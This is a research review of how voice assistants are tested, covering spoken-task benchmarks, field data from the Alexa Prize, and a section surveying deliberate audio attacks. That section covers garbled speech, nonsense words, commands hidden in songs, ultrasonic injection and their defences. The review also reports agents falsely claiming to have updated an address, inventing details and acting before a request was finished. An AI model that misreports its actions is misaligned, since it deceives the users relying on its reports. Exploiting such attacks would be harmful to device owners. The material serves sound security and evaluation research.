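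These differences are uncertain. Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks twice in each condition, and the pooled results imply that OpenAI's clean score fell from 71% in the first run to about 64% in the second, though nothing had changed. Effects of 2 to 4 points could easily be chance. xAI's agent also did worse with accents alone (30%) than with accents, noise and interruptions together (39%). Ray and colleagues suggest that the other difficulties partly compensated for the accents, but a simpler explanation is that the accents-only score was low by chance. The overall drop from clean to realistic conditions is more certain, because it was statistically significant for all three agents across both runs.

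The accent condition varies other features of speech along with the accent. Its characters include a man from Dhaka whose voice sounds far away, a woman from Sichuan who talks fast and sounds distracted, and a woman in her early eighties. An agent may therefore have had trouble with the distance or the pace rather than the pronunciation.

Ray and colleagues also measured how the agents handled the conversation itself in the realistic condition.

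| Agent | Average delay | Replied or gave way when it should | Turns in which it cut the caller off | Ignored sounds that needed no reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14 s | 69% | 21% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 0.90 s | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| xAI | 1.15 s | 83% | 84% | 57% |

OpenAI's perfect score in the second column and very poor score in the last probably have the same cause. An agent that reacts to every sound never misses a request, but it also stops talking when the caller coughs. xAI's agent completed the most tasks overall but interrupted in 84% of turns, so task completion alone is a poor measure of the caller's experience.

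### Ninety-one failed calls

To find out why calls failed, two raters labelled the first serious error in each of 91 calls. The calls came from two groups of tasks. In the first, two text models had succeeded but most voice agents had failed even with clean audio. In the second, most voice agents had succeeded with clean audio but failed in the realistic condition.

| First serious error | Failed even when clean (43 calls) | Failed only when realistic (48 calls) |
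|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned or acted wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent went silent or missed the caller's speech | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 |

Mishearing was the first error in fewer than a quarter of the failures with clean audio, and even with noise it was only as common as reasoning errors. The text models had completed the tasks in the clean-audio group, so difficulty alone doesn't explain those failures. In one call, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having tried to update anything.

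Mishearing mattered most at the start of a call, when the agent had to confirm who was calling. If it couldn't catch a name, even one spelled out letter by letter, it couldn't go on with the call. A home assistant already knows whose account it is using, so it would rarely have this problem, although it can still send a message to the wrong person if it mishears a surname.

The simulated caller was at fault in 14 of the 91 calls. Ray and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from the agents, which seems right for these calls. But they picked the tasks for their pattern of successes and failures, so the proportions may differ for failed calls in general.

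The simulation makes some things too easy. Its accents are synthetic, and the earlier comparisons of synthetic and recorded voices suggest that real accents would hurt performance more. The caller has a perfect memory and more patience than most people, and the database responds instantly. The test is harsh in other ways, since the caller has instructions to be vague at first and make the agent draw out information. It is hard to say whether the test is easier or harder than real calls overall. None of the three agents is Alexa, Siri or Google's home assistant, and a product adds its own microphones, wake word and safeguards to whatever model it uses. Sierra has a commercial interest in how people judge voice agents, but it has published the code, so others can repeat the test.

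### The same call five times

In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tried to fix some of these weaknesses. They vary the simulated caller's accent, noise and personality independently, and automatic checks throw out any call in which the caller departs from its script. In a trial with four agents, the checks rejected 12% of calls. Some of those calls would otherwise have lowered the agents' scores for mistakes the agents hadn't made.

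They tested 12 systems on 213 tasks in airline service, human resources and computer support, repeating every task five times. This shows whether a system is reliable or only sometimes lucky. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of attempts at task $i$ that succeed, the chance of succeeding $k$ times in a row, averaged over $N$ tasks, is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i^{\,k}$$

Consistency matters to someone who makes the same request every evening. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 met the accuracy standard in 47% of calls. It met the standard at least once in five attempts on 71% of tasks, but its average chance of meeting it all five times was 28%.

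Accuracy also required more than a correct database. GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the database in the correct state in 74% of calls, but many of those calls failed because the agent had broken a rule, for example by misstating a fee or skipping a confirmation.

Bogavelli and colleagues then repeated 90 of the tasks with a French accent, with coffee shop noise, and with both. The seven cascaded systems' average completion rate fell by 10 percentage points with the accent, 10 with the noise, and 19 with both. The three speech-to-speech models' average fell by less than 5 points even with both, though they became worse at taking turns. Cascaded systems that transcribed names and codes more accurately also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. But there were only seven of these systems, and some of the correlation may arise because developers pair good recognisers with good language models.

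GPT-Realtime-1.5 lost 11 points to accents in τ-Voice, but here a French accent had no significant effect on its accuracy. The tests used different accents, and the τ-Voice characters also differed in pace and manner, a confound that Bogavelli and colleagues set out to avoid. A nonsignificant result on 90 tasks also doesn't rule out an effect.

Neither design is clearly better in these results. The most accurate system, a cascaded one using GPT-5.4, met the standard in 50% of calls but took more than five seconds to reply on turns where it had to use a tool. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) also found cascaded systems ahead. It used more than 6,000 synthetic spoken requests in English and six Indian languages to check whether a model chose the right tool and filled in the right details. The best English average was 60.6%, and all the models struggled when one step depended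 on another, such as finding the user's location before booking a cab. But these requests were fluent and usually short, and no speaker changed their mind halfway through.

### Acting before the speaker has finished

A fast voice agent can act on a request before the speaker changes their mind. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, tested this with 100 recordings of 12 real speakers, some of them native speakers of Korean or Russian. The speakers mostly used the microphones built into their own devices. Each request called for one or more tools, such as a flight search. To pass, an agent had to use exactly the expected tools with exactly the right details.

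In one recording the speaker asks about flights to Rome on 1 June, then changes the city to Milan and the date to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 started searching for flights to Rome 2.27 seconds before the speaker had finished. A cascaded system of Whisper, GPT-4o and a synthesiser also searched for Rome. Lin and colleagues attribute this to Whisper finalising the transcript before the correction came, so that GPT-4o never received it. Of the six systems, only GPT-Realtime got the tools, the details and the spoken reply all correct.

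GPT-Realtime passed 59% of the recordings with self-corrections, the cascaded system passed 18%, and the other four systems passed between 29% and 47%. Lin and colleagues count 21 such recordings, but their reported percentages fit a total of 17, which would mean 10 passes for GPT-Realtime, 8 for the runner-up and 3 for the cascaded system. GPT-Realtime's lead over the runner-up could easily be luck, but its lead over the cascaded system is harder to explain that way and fits the earlier finding that corrections are among the hardest parts of unscripted speech.

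Starting early isn't always a mistake, since a search for the wrong city does no harm if the agent searches again before it answers. But if the agent books a flight or unlocks a door too early, the correction comes too late to prevent the action. An agent could look things up while the user is still talking but hold back anything it can't undo. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026), which reuses these recordings, divides the work in a similar way. One part of the system fills pauses with phrases like "Okay, I am here" and keeps listening, so the tool call usually takes the whole request into account. A rival system that waits for the user to finish did better on some measures because it never acts prematurely.

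Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 requests, yet it still used its tools in 86% of those silent cases. A user can see that a lamp has turned on, but one who hears no confirmation of a timer may ask again and set a second one.

### Other people in the room

In τ-Voice, the agents correctly ignored speech not meant for them only 45% (Google), 21% (xAI) and 10% (OpenAI) of the time. This speech consisted of short stock phrases such as "give me a moment", spoken to nobody in particular. Ignoring it is a mild version of the problem for a smart speaker in a living room, which picks up the television and everyone's speech, whereas a customer service agent usually has to listen only to the caller.

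*Still Between Us?* (2026) tests a harder version, in which a second person interrupts while the user is talking to the model. The model can't always tell from the words alone how to respond. "No, make it fifty" is a correction if the user says it, but may not be if another person does. The study's training data therefore includes examples meant to stop a model from relying on wording alone and make it attend to who is speaking. According to Ivry and colleagues, the study shows that assistants can mistake a bystander's interjection for the user's own correction. The right response depends partly on preference, since a couple planning dinner may want the assistant to listen to both of them. The study used human raters to check that people liked its proposed responses.

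WearVox, a set of recordings for assistants in wearable devices such as smart glasses, also tests whether a model ignores side conversations. Its other tasks include answering questions, translating speech and choosing tools. *JOVE ICE* (2026) used 4,260 of WearVox's items in a text-only evaluation, which leaves out the sound of the voices. Choosing the right tool in WearVox doesn't show that the action would have worked.

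### Picking up after an interruption

*IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested how voice agents reply after a user interrupts, using 428 interruptions in synthetic conversations. Some interruptions corrected an earlier detail, some changed the subject, and some were only an "mm-hm". For each one, the tested model received the conversation up to that point and produced the next reply. A language model then judged whether the reply moved the task forward better than GPT-4o Audio's did, and whether it met two to four requirements, such as accepting a corrected email address without losing its place.

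Several leading models had the most trouble with the "mm-hm". They should have ignored it and finished their sentence, but OpenAI's models did so only 7% to 31% of the time. The newer Gemini 3 models did so less often (13% to 32%) than the Gemini 2.5 models (62% to 68%). In τ-Voice, OpenAI's agent also stopped or restarted at nearly every "mm-hmm".

Tang and colleagues also ran the matched comparison that τ-Voice lacks, by giving some of the models the same conversations as text. The six Gemini configurations' audio and text scores differed by less than one percentage point on both measures. Nine configurations of openly available models scored about 8 points lower with audio than with text on moving the task forward, and about 6 points lower on the specific requirements. Tang and colleagues left out OpenAI's models because they don't accept text-only input.

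Hearing the words wasn't the obstacle for Gemini, then, which supports the τ-Voice finding that much goes wrong even in clean conditions. But the audio was synthetic and about as easy as it could be. The pipeline regenerated any clip whose Whisper transcript didn't match, which tends to remove clips that a recogniser would mishear. The result doesn't show that Gemini would do equally well with noisy speech, such as a child talking over a running tap.

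### Fifteen Oak Street

When part of a request is missing, the best reply is often a question. *Pardon?* (2026) tests whether models can tell when to ask one by blanking out parts of spoken material. If the remaining audio still contains the answer, the model has to give it, and asking for clarification counts as a failure. If the crucial part is gone, the model has to ask. Ivry and colleagues report that models that answer well may still fail to ask when they need to. The prompt doesn't tell the models that they may ask, so the test measures their default behaviour, and a product with better instructions might do better.

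An assistant that asks a clarifying question must also use the answer. Ivry and colleagues propose a test procedure called TRACE that follows a request through to its outcome. In their example, a user says, "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street," but noise makes "fifteen" sound like "fifty." If the assistant places the order immediately, the package goes to the wrong house. Checking the number first adds a question to the conversation but gets the package to the right address.

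For the test, Ivry and colleagues replace "fifteen" with silence, so that even careful listening can't recover it. They give the original recording and the altered copy to the same assistant, with the same settings and a new conversation each time. The assistant must not guess or place a wrong order, even one it later cancels. The table shows hypothetical counts for ten recordings, which they chose to illustrate the scoring.

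| What the assistant does | Package on its way to 15 Oak Street | Forbidden action | Success | Original recording | Number removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders correctly at once | Yes | No | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| Orders to the wrong address, then replaces the order when the user objects | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Asks for the number, then orders correctly | Yes | No | Yes | 0 | 6 |
| Asks for the number, but the user gives up | No | No | No | 0 | 2 |
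| Guesses the number and happens to be right | Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 2 |

The assistant fails in one of ten conversations when the request is complete and in four of ten when the number is removed. In this matched comparison, removing the number therefore lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points, from 90% to 60%. Someone who had tested only the recordings without the number might blame its absence for all four failures.

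If we checked only where the package ends up, the assistant would go from ten successes to eight, a drop of only 20 points, because the lucky guesses and the wrong order that the user caught in time would count as successes. Any test that checks only the final state of a database has the same problem. For example, if the assistant unlocks a front door by mistake and locks it again a minute later, the door ends up in the right state even though a burglar could have walked in while it was unlocked.

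The table also includes the extra effort for the user, measured in extra turns, which rise from an average of 0.1 to 0.8 even though most of the packages still arrive. An assistant could avoid every wrong order by asking about every detail, but people wouldn't want to use it. Reporting successes, forbidden actions and extra turns separately shows this tradeoff.

TRACE is still a proposal, and Ivry and colleagues list testing it on real agents as the next step. Ten recordings would be far too few for that test, since a rise in forbidden actions from one to two could be chance. The example also adds no noise to the user's answer to the follow-up question, although in a real kitchen the tap that drowned out "fifteen" would probably still be running.

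## Deliberate attacks on commercial assistants

In the simulated calls, background voices and interruptions misled the agents by accident. Attack research tests whether someone can mislead an assistant on purpose, using a sound that the device acts on but people nearby don't recognise as a command. Shouting "Alexa, unlock the door" through a letterbox wouldn't meet this definition even if it unlocked the door, because people nearby would recognise the command.

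| Kind of sound | What people hear | What the attacker exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled speech | Noise or a badly distorted voice | The recogniser uses only some features of a sound, and these can survive distortion that confuses people |
| Nonsense words | Made-up words that rhyme with a command | The recogniser tries to match every sound to a real word |
| Commands hidden in music | A song, often with some noise in it | Small changes to the sound can alter the transcript without forming words that people can make out |
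| Sound outside human hearing | Nothing | The microphone converts the signal into the frequency range of speech |

### Garbled speech and nonsense words

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) tested garbled speech on Google Now, Google's assistant at the time. The title comes from a phrase that the assistant often misheard as its wake phrase, "OK Google". The researchers distorted recordings of five commands, including the wake phrase, a phone call and a text message. Two of them listened to about 500 versions each and picked 105, and the team then favoured those that crowd workers found hardest to understand. Every recording they finally selected worked on a Samsung phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeakers, in a fairly quiet room.

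The measure of how well people understood a command was the number of sounds they got wrong divided by the number of sounds in the command, much like a word error rate. More than 95% of listeners transcribed the undistorted "OK Google" perfectly. For the garbled version, the median listener made as many errors as there were sounds in the phrase. Listeners did better with the longer commands, which gave them more context to guess from, and with "facebook.com" than with the less well-known "xkcd.com".

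These listeners could replay the recordings and earned a bonus for a correct answer, so someone who hears a command once in a lift would probably understand less. But the team had chosen the best of about a thousand recordings, so their success rate doesn't apply to garbled commands in general.

Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2019), in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, used made-up words instead. In a preliminary test, they said "voo terg spron" to Google Assistant three times, and it transcribed the phrase as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". A person can decide that a sound isn't a word, but the assistant either matched it to real words or reported that it hadn't understood. The recogniser's bias towards probable words helps the attacker, because once it has transcribed one nonsense word as "turn", it is more likely to transcribe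 what follows as "light".

Bispham and colleagues fed Google Assistant audio files of nonsense words that rhymed with its commands. It took about 2,000 tests to find 15 that triggered an action, and they found 15 more that worked as the wake phrase. They combined these into 225 full commands and played them from a phone to a microphone. Only four worked, one turning on a light and three turning it red, and these didn't work reliably when replayed. The assistant ran as software on a computer, not on a Google speaker, and they don't give the distance between the phone and the microphone.

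Seventeen people then listened to 12 successful nonsense commands from both the file and loudspeaker tests. Three recognised one command as "turn on light", but nobody recognised any of the other commands or the wake phrase, and one listener heard "hands off the yacht".

In the Alexa part of the study, Bispham and colleagues attacked a different component. They built a dummy banking service in Amazon's developer console and gave it eight sample sentences for each of three tasks. When they replaced "how much money do I have" with "how much ice-cream do I have", the service still gave a bank balance. "I have spent my life doing this" triggered a list of transactions. The service rejected some other sentences, such as "the bill was passed".

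This is over-stability, the fault that Niu and Bansal tested for by negating sentences, and here the wrong action is easy to identify. But the service was trained on far fewer examples than a real bank's would be, and the test skipped waking Alexa and opening the service. The test shows that a small, poorly trained service can make this mistake, but it doesn't show that a stranger could have checked someone's balance by talking about ice cream.

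### Commands hidden in songs

The first two studies used sounds that people would find odd. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) hid commands in songs so that listeners would be less suspicious. They couldn't inspect the companies' recognisers, so they trained a small imitation of each one on transcripts from the company's online service. Then they searched for changes to the songs that worked on both the imitation and an unrelated open recogniser.

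The researchers tried ten commands each on Google Assistant, Google Home, the Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana. Of the 40, 39 worked, and the one failure was on Google Home. A command counted as working if the device carried it out at least twice in 30 plays. This is a reasonable standard for an attacker who can keep a song playing, but it gives little indication of how often a command works when the song plays once.

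In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues played eight commands ten times each, with the loudspeaker 5 to 15 centimetres from the device.

| Sound | Commands carried out |
|---|---|
| Ordinary synthesised speech | 80 of 80 |
| Song altered by the new method | 46 of 80 |
| Song altered by an older method, made for an open recogniser | 0 of 80 |
| Song with the spoken command mixed in | 42 of 80 |

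The last row is a useful control because anyone can make such a mixture with audio software. The mixture worked about as often as the new method, but 43% of listeners recognized more than half of the command's words on first hearing. With the new method, no listeners did on first hearing and only 1.4% did on a second.

Two-thirds of listeners heard noise in the altered songs, though, and another 16% thought someone was talking in the background. People couldn't understand the commands, but the odd sound might well have led them to turn the music off.

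Most of these tests used a loudspeaker very close to the device. The longest distance was two metres, for a command telling an Echo to turn off the light. One of the Cortana commands worked from up to half a metre away. Success also varied with the volume and brand of the loudspeaker.

### From an audio file to a living room

The older method's 80 failures are typical of attacks designed for open models. Abdullah and colleagues list 18 attacks published up to 2020, and only eight worked through the air. Most of the others worked only when researchers gave the recogniser an audio file directly.

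An audio file reaches the recogniser exactly as the attacker made it. When the sound is played aloud, the loudspeaker makes some frequencies stronger and others weaker, the room adds echoes and noise, and the microphone adds more distortion. Ordinary speech usually survives this because it contains far more information than the recogniser needs, but a hidden command may depend on small, precise changes that get lost on the way. The nonsense words seem to show the same effect, since all the parts had worked as files but only 4 of the 225 combinations worked through the air. However, Bispham and colleagues also changed the speech synthesiser and the version of Google's software between the two tests, so playing the sounds aloud may not explain the whole drop.

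Abdullah and colleagues estimate that in an average American room an attacker's loudspeaker could be up to 20 feet (6 metres) from the assistant. But in their survey, attacks with garbled speech had worked from 30 to 50 centimetres and those with songs from two metres at most. The exception was an attack that used a laser instead of sound and worked from 110 metres.

A closed product is also harder to attack because an attacker usually can't inspect its recogniser. The attacker could build the attack on an open model instead, but tests by Abdullah and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would transfer. None of the 17,243 recordings that made one copy of an open recogniser transcribe a phrase such as "open the door" worked on any other copy, and neither did about 240,000 more made with a second method. The researchers attribute this to tiny random differences in how graphics processors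 carry out the training calculations, which give each copy slightly different boundaries between transcripts.

Some recordings did transfer when the attacker aimed only for the recogniser's second choice of transcript for the original recording, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". With this target, 6.5% of the lightly distorted recordings and 40% of the heavily distorted ones transferred. Making a recogniser get something wrong is therefore much easier than making it transcribe a particular command.

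*Devil's Whisper* avoided part of this problem by training its imitation models on each company's own transcripts. It also showed that attacks can sometimes transfer between assistants. Apple offered no public transcription service to imitate, but in January 2019 seven songs made to attack other assistants also worked on Siri.

Attacks don't always transfer, even between systems made by the same company. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, repeated two older attacks that use garbled speech. They sent the audio files to three online transcription services and played the sounds to five assistants from 50 centimetres away. The table shows successes out of ten.

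| System | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Google transcription service | 9 | 9 |
| Amazon transcription service | 9 | 8 |
| Microsoft transcription service | 10 | 10 |
| Google Home | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon Echo | 2 | 3 |
| Apple Siri | 0 | 0 |
| Samsung Bixby | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 1 | 2 |

These attacks worked nearly every time on the online services, but on the products the first method succeeded in only 4 of 50 attempts and the second in 7 of 50. The services received files and the products received sound, so the test can't separate the effect of the room from that of the product. The wake word was a particular obstacle, as none of the garbled versions was recognised accurately. Longer phrases like "turn on airplane mode" did better because the recogniser could use the context, as listeners could in 2015.

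The garbled recordings made with the first method in this test scored above 0.5 out of 1 on a standard measure of intelligibility, and Wang and colleagues think people might be able to make out the commands.

### Sound that nobody can hear

An ultrasonic attack doesn't need to disguise its commands, because the sound is too high for people to hear. The electronics of a microphone can shift part of that sound into the normal range of speech, and the recogniser then treats it as a voice. Abdullah and colleagues report that such attacks had worked on Alexa, Siri and Google Home by 2020. These attacks don't depend on the weaknesses of one neural network, so replacing the recogniser may not stop them.

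*A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) tested an attack on twelve devices and five assistants, including Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. The attack worked from more than four metres away in four test scenarios, although the study counts a distance as within range if at least half of the attempts succeed there. Four metres is twice the longest distance in *Devil's Whisper* and would cover much of a living room.

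*SUAD* (2025) sent ultrasound through solid material instead of air, which lets an attack get past a barrier. The attack activated the assistants on six smartphones with success rates above 89.8%.

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) tested a method for protecting people's privacy by altering speech so that recognisers can't transcribe it correctly. The researchers played the altered speech from a laptop to Siri on an iPhone and to the Google Assistant and Alexa apps on another phone. The method worked in 93% of tests on Siri and 73% on Google Assistant, and did worst on Alexa. These rates are high for speech played through the air, but the method only has to produce a wrong transcript, not a chosen one. This fits Abdullah and colleagues' finding that small errors transfer but commands don't.

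All of these tests predate Apple's release of its new Siri in September 2026. The study of twelve devices dates from January 2025, so it almost certainly tested the old Alexa. A song that fooled the Echo's recogniser in 2019 probably wouldn't work on Alexa+. Ultrasound is a more plausible threat to the new assistants, because it exploits the microphone and many people will run the new software on devices they already own. Hidden instructions in messages or calendar entries have also misled assistants based on language models, so not every attack needs sound.

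### Why a better listener can be easier to attack

A successful attack proves that the tested version had a vulnerability, but the Echo results suggest that a vulnerable product can still cope well with a noisy kitchen. The songs in *Devil's Whisper* worked for all ten commands on the Echo but for only four on Amazon's transcription service. The service also failed to recognise some of the same commands in plain synthesised speech, whereas the Echo always recognised them.

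Chen and colleagues suggest that Amazon may have used different models for the two systems or set the Echo to accept commands with less certainty. If the second explanation is right, the setting that lets an Echo act on a mumbled request from across the room also lets it act on a distorted voice in a song. The privacy test is consistent with this, since Alexa was the hardest assistant to confuse and the researchers attribute this to its better recognition. Attacks also succeeded most often on the Echo among the five products in Wang and colleagues' table, though a difference of one or two in ten could easily be chance.

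A tester can't use an attack's success rate to estimate how often an assistant will misunderstand its owner. Words that sound like the wake word are one partial exception, because they also cause accidental activations. Wang and colleagues found phrases like "hey sirr e" that woke Siri every time, but most people would also hear that as "Hey Siri", so it barely counts as a hidden command.

A failed attack is just as easy to overinterpret. Siri's score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues were also repeating published attacks, whereas a determined attacker would adjust the sound until it worked. Even if garbled speech never works on Siri, ultrasound might, because it exploits a different weakness.

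The same attack can also matter very differently to an attacker and to a household. Chen and colleagues describe someone broadcasting a song that contains a hidden command to a navigation app on the radio. If the song reached 10,000 phones and the command worked on one in a hundred, the attacker would misdirect 100 drivers. Any one driver's risk would depend mostly on whether anyone ever broadcast such a song.

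### Fixes and what they cost

Chen and colleagues contacted the companies and were still waiting for answers when their paper appeared. By July 2019, the songs that had worked on Siri in January no longer did. The team then tried eight simple mixtures of a song and a spoken command, and only one worked. They suspect Apple had updated Siri to ignore speech with music in the background.

That would be an effective defence against commands in songs, but it could also make Siri ignore someone who asks for the next track while music is playing. The researchers didn't test whether it does. They also can't rule out that a routine update to the recogniser stopped the songs from working, as even small updates often do.

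Another defence is to check who is speaking. Wang and colleagues tried to wake Siri and Bixby with synthetic copies of their owners' voices. Copies made from a short sample never worked, and at least half of the copies failed even with the best cloning method. Anyone could wake Alexa, which checked the voice only for certain private tasks, such as email and purchases. A stricter check would stop more strangers, but it would also stop guests and possibly an owner with a heavy cold.

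An assistant can also process the sound before recognising it. Chen and colleagues reduced the detail in recordings that had fooled IBM's recogniser. A moderate reduction left only 20% of the hidden commands working, and a slightly stronger one left none. They report that the recogniser still understood ordinary speech, but give no accuracy figures, and they warn that an attacker who knew about the defence could design around it. To defend against ultrasound attacks, *SUAD* uses a second inaudible signal to scramble the hidden command. The study reports that this blocks more than 98% of such attacks and doesn't affect normal speech.

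Training the recogniser on attacks is less promising. Abdullah and colleagues argue that it can make ordinary recognition worse, though they don't measure the loss. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which it made attacks less successful but lowered accuracy on clean speech, and training took more than ten times as long. The nearest comparison with a figure for lost accuracy is the text experiment at Facebook, in which the strongest training against paraphrases lowered accuracy on ordinary requests by 3.5 percentage points.

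Even a much smaller loss would be noticeable at home. If a household makes 20 requests a day and a defence wrongly rejects 1% of them, about six requests a month will fail even if no one ever attacks the assistant. That could be acceptable for unlocking a door, but probably not for setting a timer, so it makes sense to apply the strictest checks only to actions that could do serious harm.

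## Observation of assistants in use by the public

An attack's success rate is weak evidence of how well an assistant serves its owners. Measuring that requires observing ordinary use, which university researchers can seldom do with a commercial product. The Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for university teams' chatbots, let some of them observe unpaid users who were at home and said whatever they liked. The chatbots made conversation and mostly couldn't carry out tasks, so the results transfer better to an assistant's open-ended answers than to its handling of lights and timers.

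### What a rating measures

A customer who said "let's chat" was connected to one of the competing bots at random and could leave at any time. According to *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, Alexa then asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" and took a spoken rating from 1 to 5. This rating measures interest in another conversation, so a bot that gets its facts wrong can still receive a 5 if the customer enjoyed talking to it.

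Users didn't have to rate their conversations, and many didn't. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, describe the University of Montreal's competition entry, which chose each reply from the suggestions of 22 smaller programs. They left unrated conversations out of their analysis and acknowledge that this introduced significant bias. Customers who left without rating had probably disliked the bot or wanted something it couldn't do, such as play music, so the average rating is probably too high.

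Ratings also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the bot. Serban and colleagues randomly assigned customers to different versions of their system. In the first test, a version trained in simulated conversations averaged 3.15, and one trained on past customers' ratings averaged 2.86. In the second test, about a week later, the order reversed, with 2.92 for the simulation-trained version and 3.06 for the other. In the third they were nearly level, at 3.06 and 3.03. Serban and colleagues suggest that more children were using the bot during the summer holidays, and that the adults who came later were less forgiving. That may be right, but the 3.15 was also the best result of six versions with about 200 raters each, so luck could explain much of the early lead.

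### Recognition errors and ratings

Since speech recognition is the obvious difference between these conversations and typed ones, a natural guess is that customers gave low ratings when the recogniser did badly. Serban and colleagues compared the ratings with the recogniser's confidence, which is its own estimate of how likely its transcript is to be correct. The rank correlation was only 0.05 to 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the conversations have exactly the same order on both measures. (A later passage in the paper calls the correlation negative, which doesn't fit these figures and is probably a slip.)

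The paper nevertheless concludes that speech recognition plays an important role in satisfaction, because everything else it tested also predicted ratings poorly. A model that used 23 features of the conversation, such as its length and whether the user sounded confused, reached a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings. Its squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for guessing the average rating every time.

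When the researchers read the logs, they found several recognition errors in most conversations, and users were clearly frustrated where there were very many, so the weak correlation doesn't show that errors were rare or harmless. If nearly every conversation contains errors, they can't do much to separate good ratings from bad ones. Confidence is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a recogniser can assign high confidence to a wrong word. And a single rating covers the whole conversation, so one misunderstanding just before the end might outweigh twenty good replies.

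### What people said to the bots

In *Viola*, Cho, Shbita and colleagues (2021) describe a bot from the University of Southern California that relied mainly on generative dialogue models. They blame many of its failures on the difference between the models' training data and what customers said. Most of the training conversations were typed by people who had time to finish their thoughts and a reason to behave well.

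Customers' utterances were much shorter. When the team tried Viola on an Alexa device themselves, they felt rushed to say everything in one go, and if they paused to think, Alexa cut them off. They believe customers learn this quickly and keep their replies short to be understood. If so, people adapt to an assistant's weaknesses, and its logs will contain fewer of the long, hesitant requests that it handles badly. A test set drawn from those logs would then overstate how well the assistant handles natural speech.

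Some utterances made no sense as transcribed. A person would ask what the speaker meant, but models that had been given only sensible messages tried to answer anyway.

For part of the contest, an update made Amazon's speech recogniser transcribe "stop", the word that ended the conversation, as "stapp", and users became more frustrated.

Other customers seem to have forgotten, or never cared, that they were talking to an experimental chatbot. They asked it to play a song or open another Alexa feature, which it couldn't do, so Cho and colleagues wrote special rules for such requests. Stanford University's bot, Chirpy Cardinal, had the same problem. When a customer said "alexa play music", its language model replied that it loved music and asked whether the customer liked live concerts. The reply is fluent and on topic, so it would probably score well in a test of only those qualities.

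Cho and colleagues also saw many customers whose only purpose was to get Viola to say something objectionable, which is a kind of adversarial evaluation by the public. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) reports that a significant subset of Chirpy Cardinal's users became verbally abusive. Others, especially those looking for company, told the bot about their personal struggles. The team didn't trust a language model to handle such disclosures alone, so they wrote a separate component that combined prepared questions and acknowledgements with short generated passages.

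Amazon supplied a filter to detect offensive speech, but it flagged the harmless sentence "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart", and the Viola team replaced it.

### Errors in a hundred replies

*Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021) is the most detailed study of errors in this setting. It examines the part of Chirpy Cardinal that composed replies with GPT-2, an early language model, during the contest that ran from December 2019 to June 2020. Each discussion began with a question written by a person about everyday life, such as the user's plans for the weekend. The model then generated 20 possible replies at each turn, and the software usually picked the longest one that contained a question.

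See and Manning drew a random sample of 100 from almost 394,000 such turns. An annotator read the conversation and the bot's reply, but not what the customer said next, so a complaint couldn't influence the judgement. The annotator also noted that the customer's last utterance was unclear in 22 of the 100 turns, because of a recognition error, a slip of the tongue, background noise or ambiguity, and that the customer had expressed dissatisfaction earlier in the conversation in 12. The last column of the table covers the 69 turns with neither problem.

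| Error in the reply | Example | All 100 turns | 69 turns with no user problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the customer | Replies to "painting" with a suggestion of fishing | 20% | 14.5% |
| Hallucination | Replies to "well i" by asking what kind of sandwich it was | 17% | 10.1% |
| Logical error | Replies to "i played tag" by asking what kind of name tag | 15% | 17.4% |
| Redundant question | Replies to "i played with my sister" by asking whether the customer has a sister | 12% | 15.9% |
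| Unclear | Replies to a garbled sentence with "What is it?" | 12% | 7.2% |
| Repetitive | Asks about today's plans again | 6% | 4.3% |
| Insulting | Replies to "nothing" by asking why the customer doesn't get a job | 1% | 1.4% |
| Any of these | | 53% | 46.4% |

The replies contained errors in 21 of the 31 turns with a user problem and 32 of the 69 without one. Unclear speech and earlier annoyance therefore made errors more likely, but removing every such turn would only have reduced the error rate from 53% to about 46%. Six years later, Ray and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated calls, where agents' performance fell more before the researchers added noise than after.

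The types of error changed more than the total number. When the customer was unclear, the model tended to respond as if they had said something more predictable, such as the name of a sandwich. When the customer was clear, a larger share of the errors were failures of reasoning or of memory for what the customer had just said. Better speech recognition would reduce the first type of error but not the second.

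These percentages depend on one person's judgement. A second annotator labelled 122 turns from the wider study, and See and Manning measured how well the two agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed fairly well on whether the customer was unclear (0.70), less well on whether the reply contained any error (0.45), and hardly at all on logical errors (0.17). Logical errors have the highest figure in the last column, but their exact share is doubtful. With only 100 turns, the overall 53% could also be off by about ten points in either direction.

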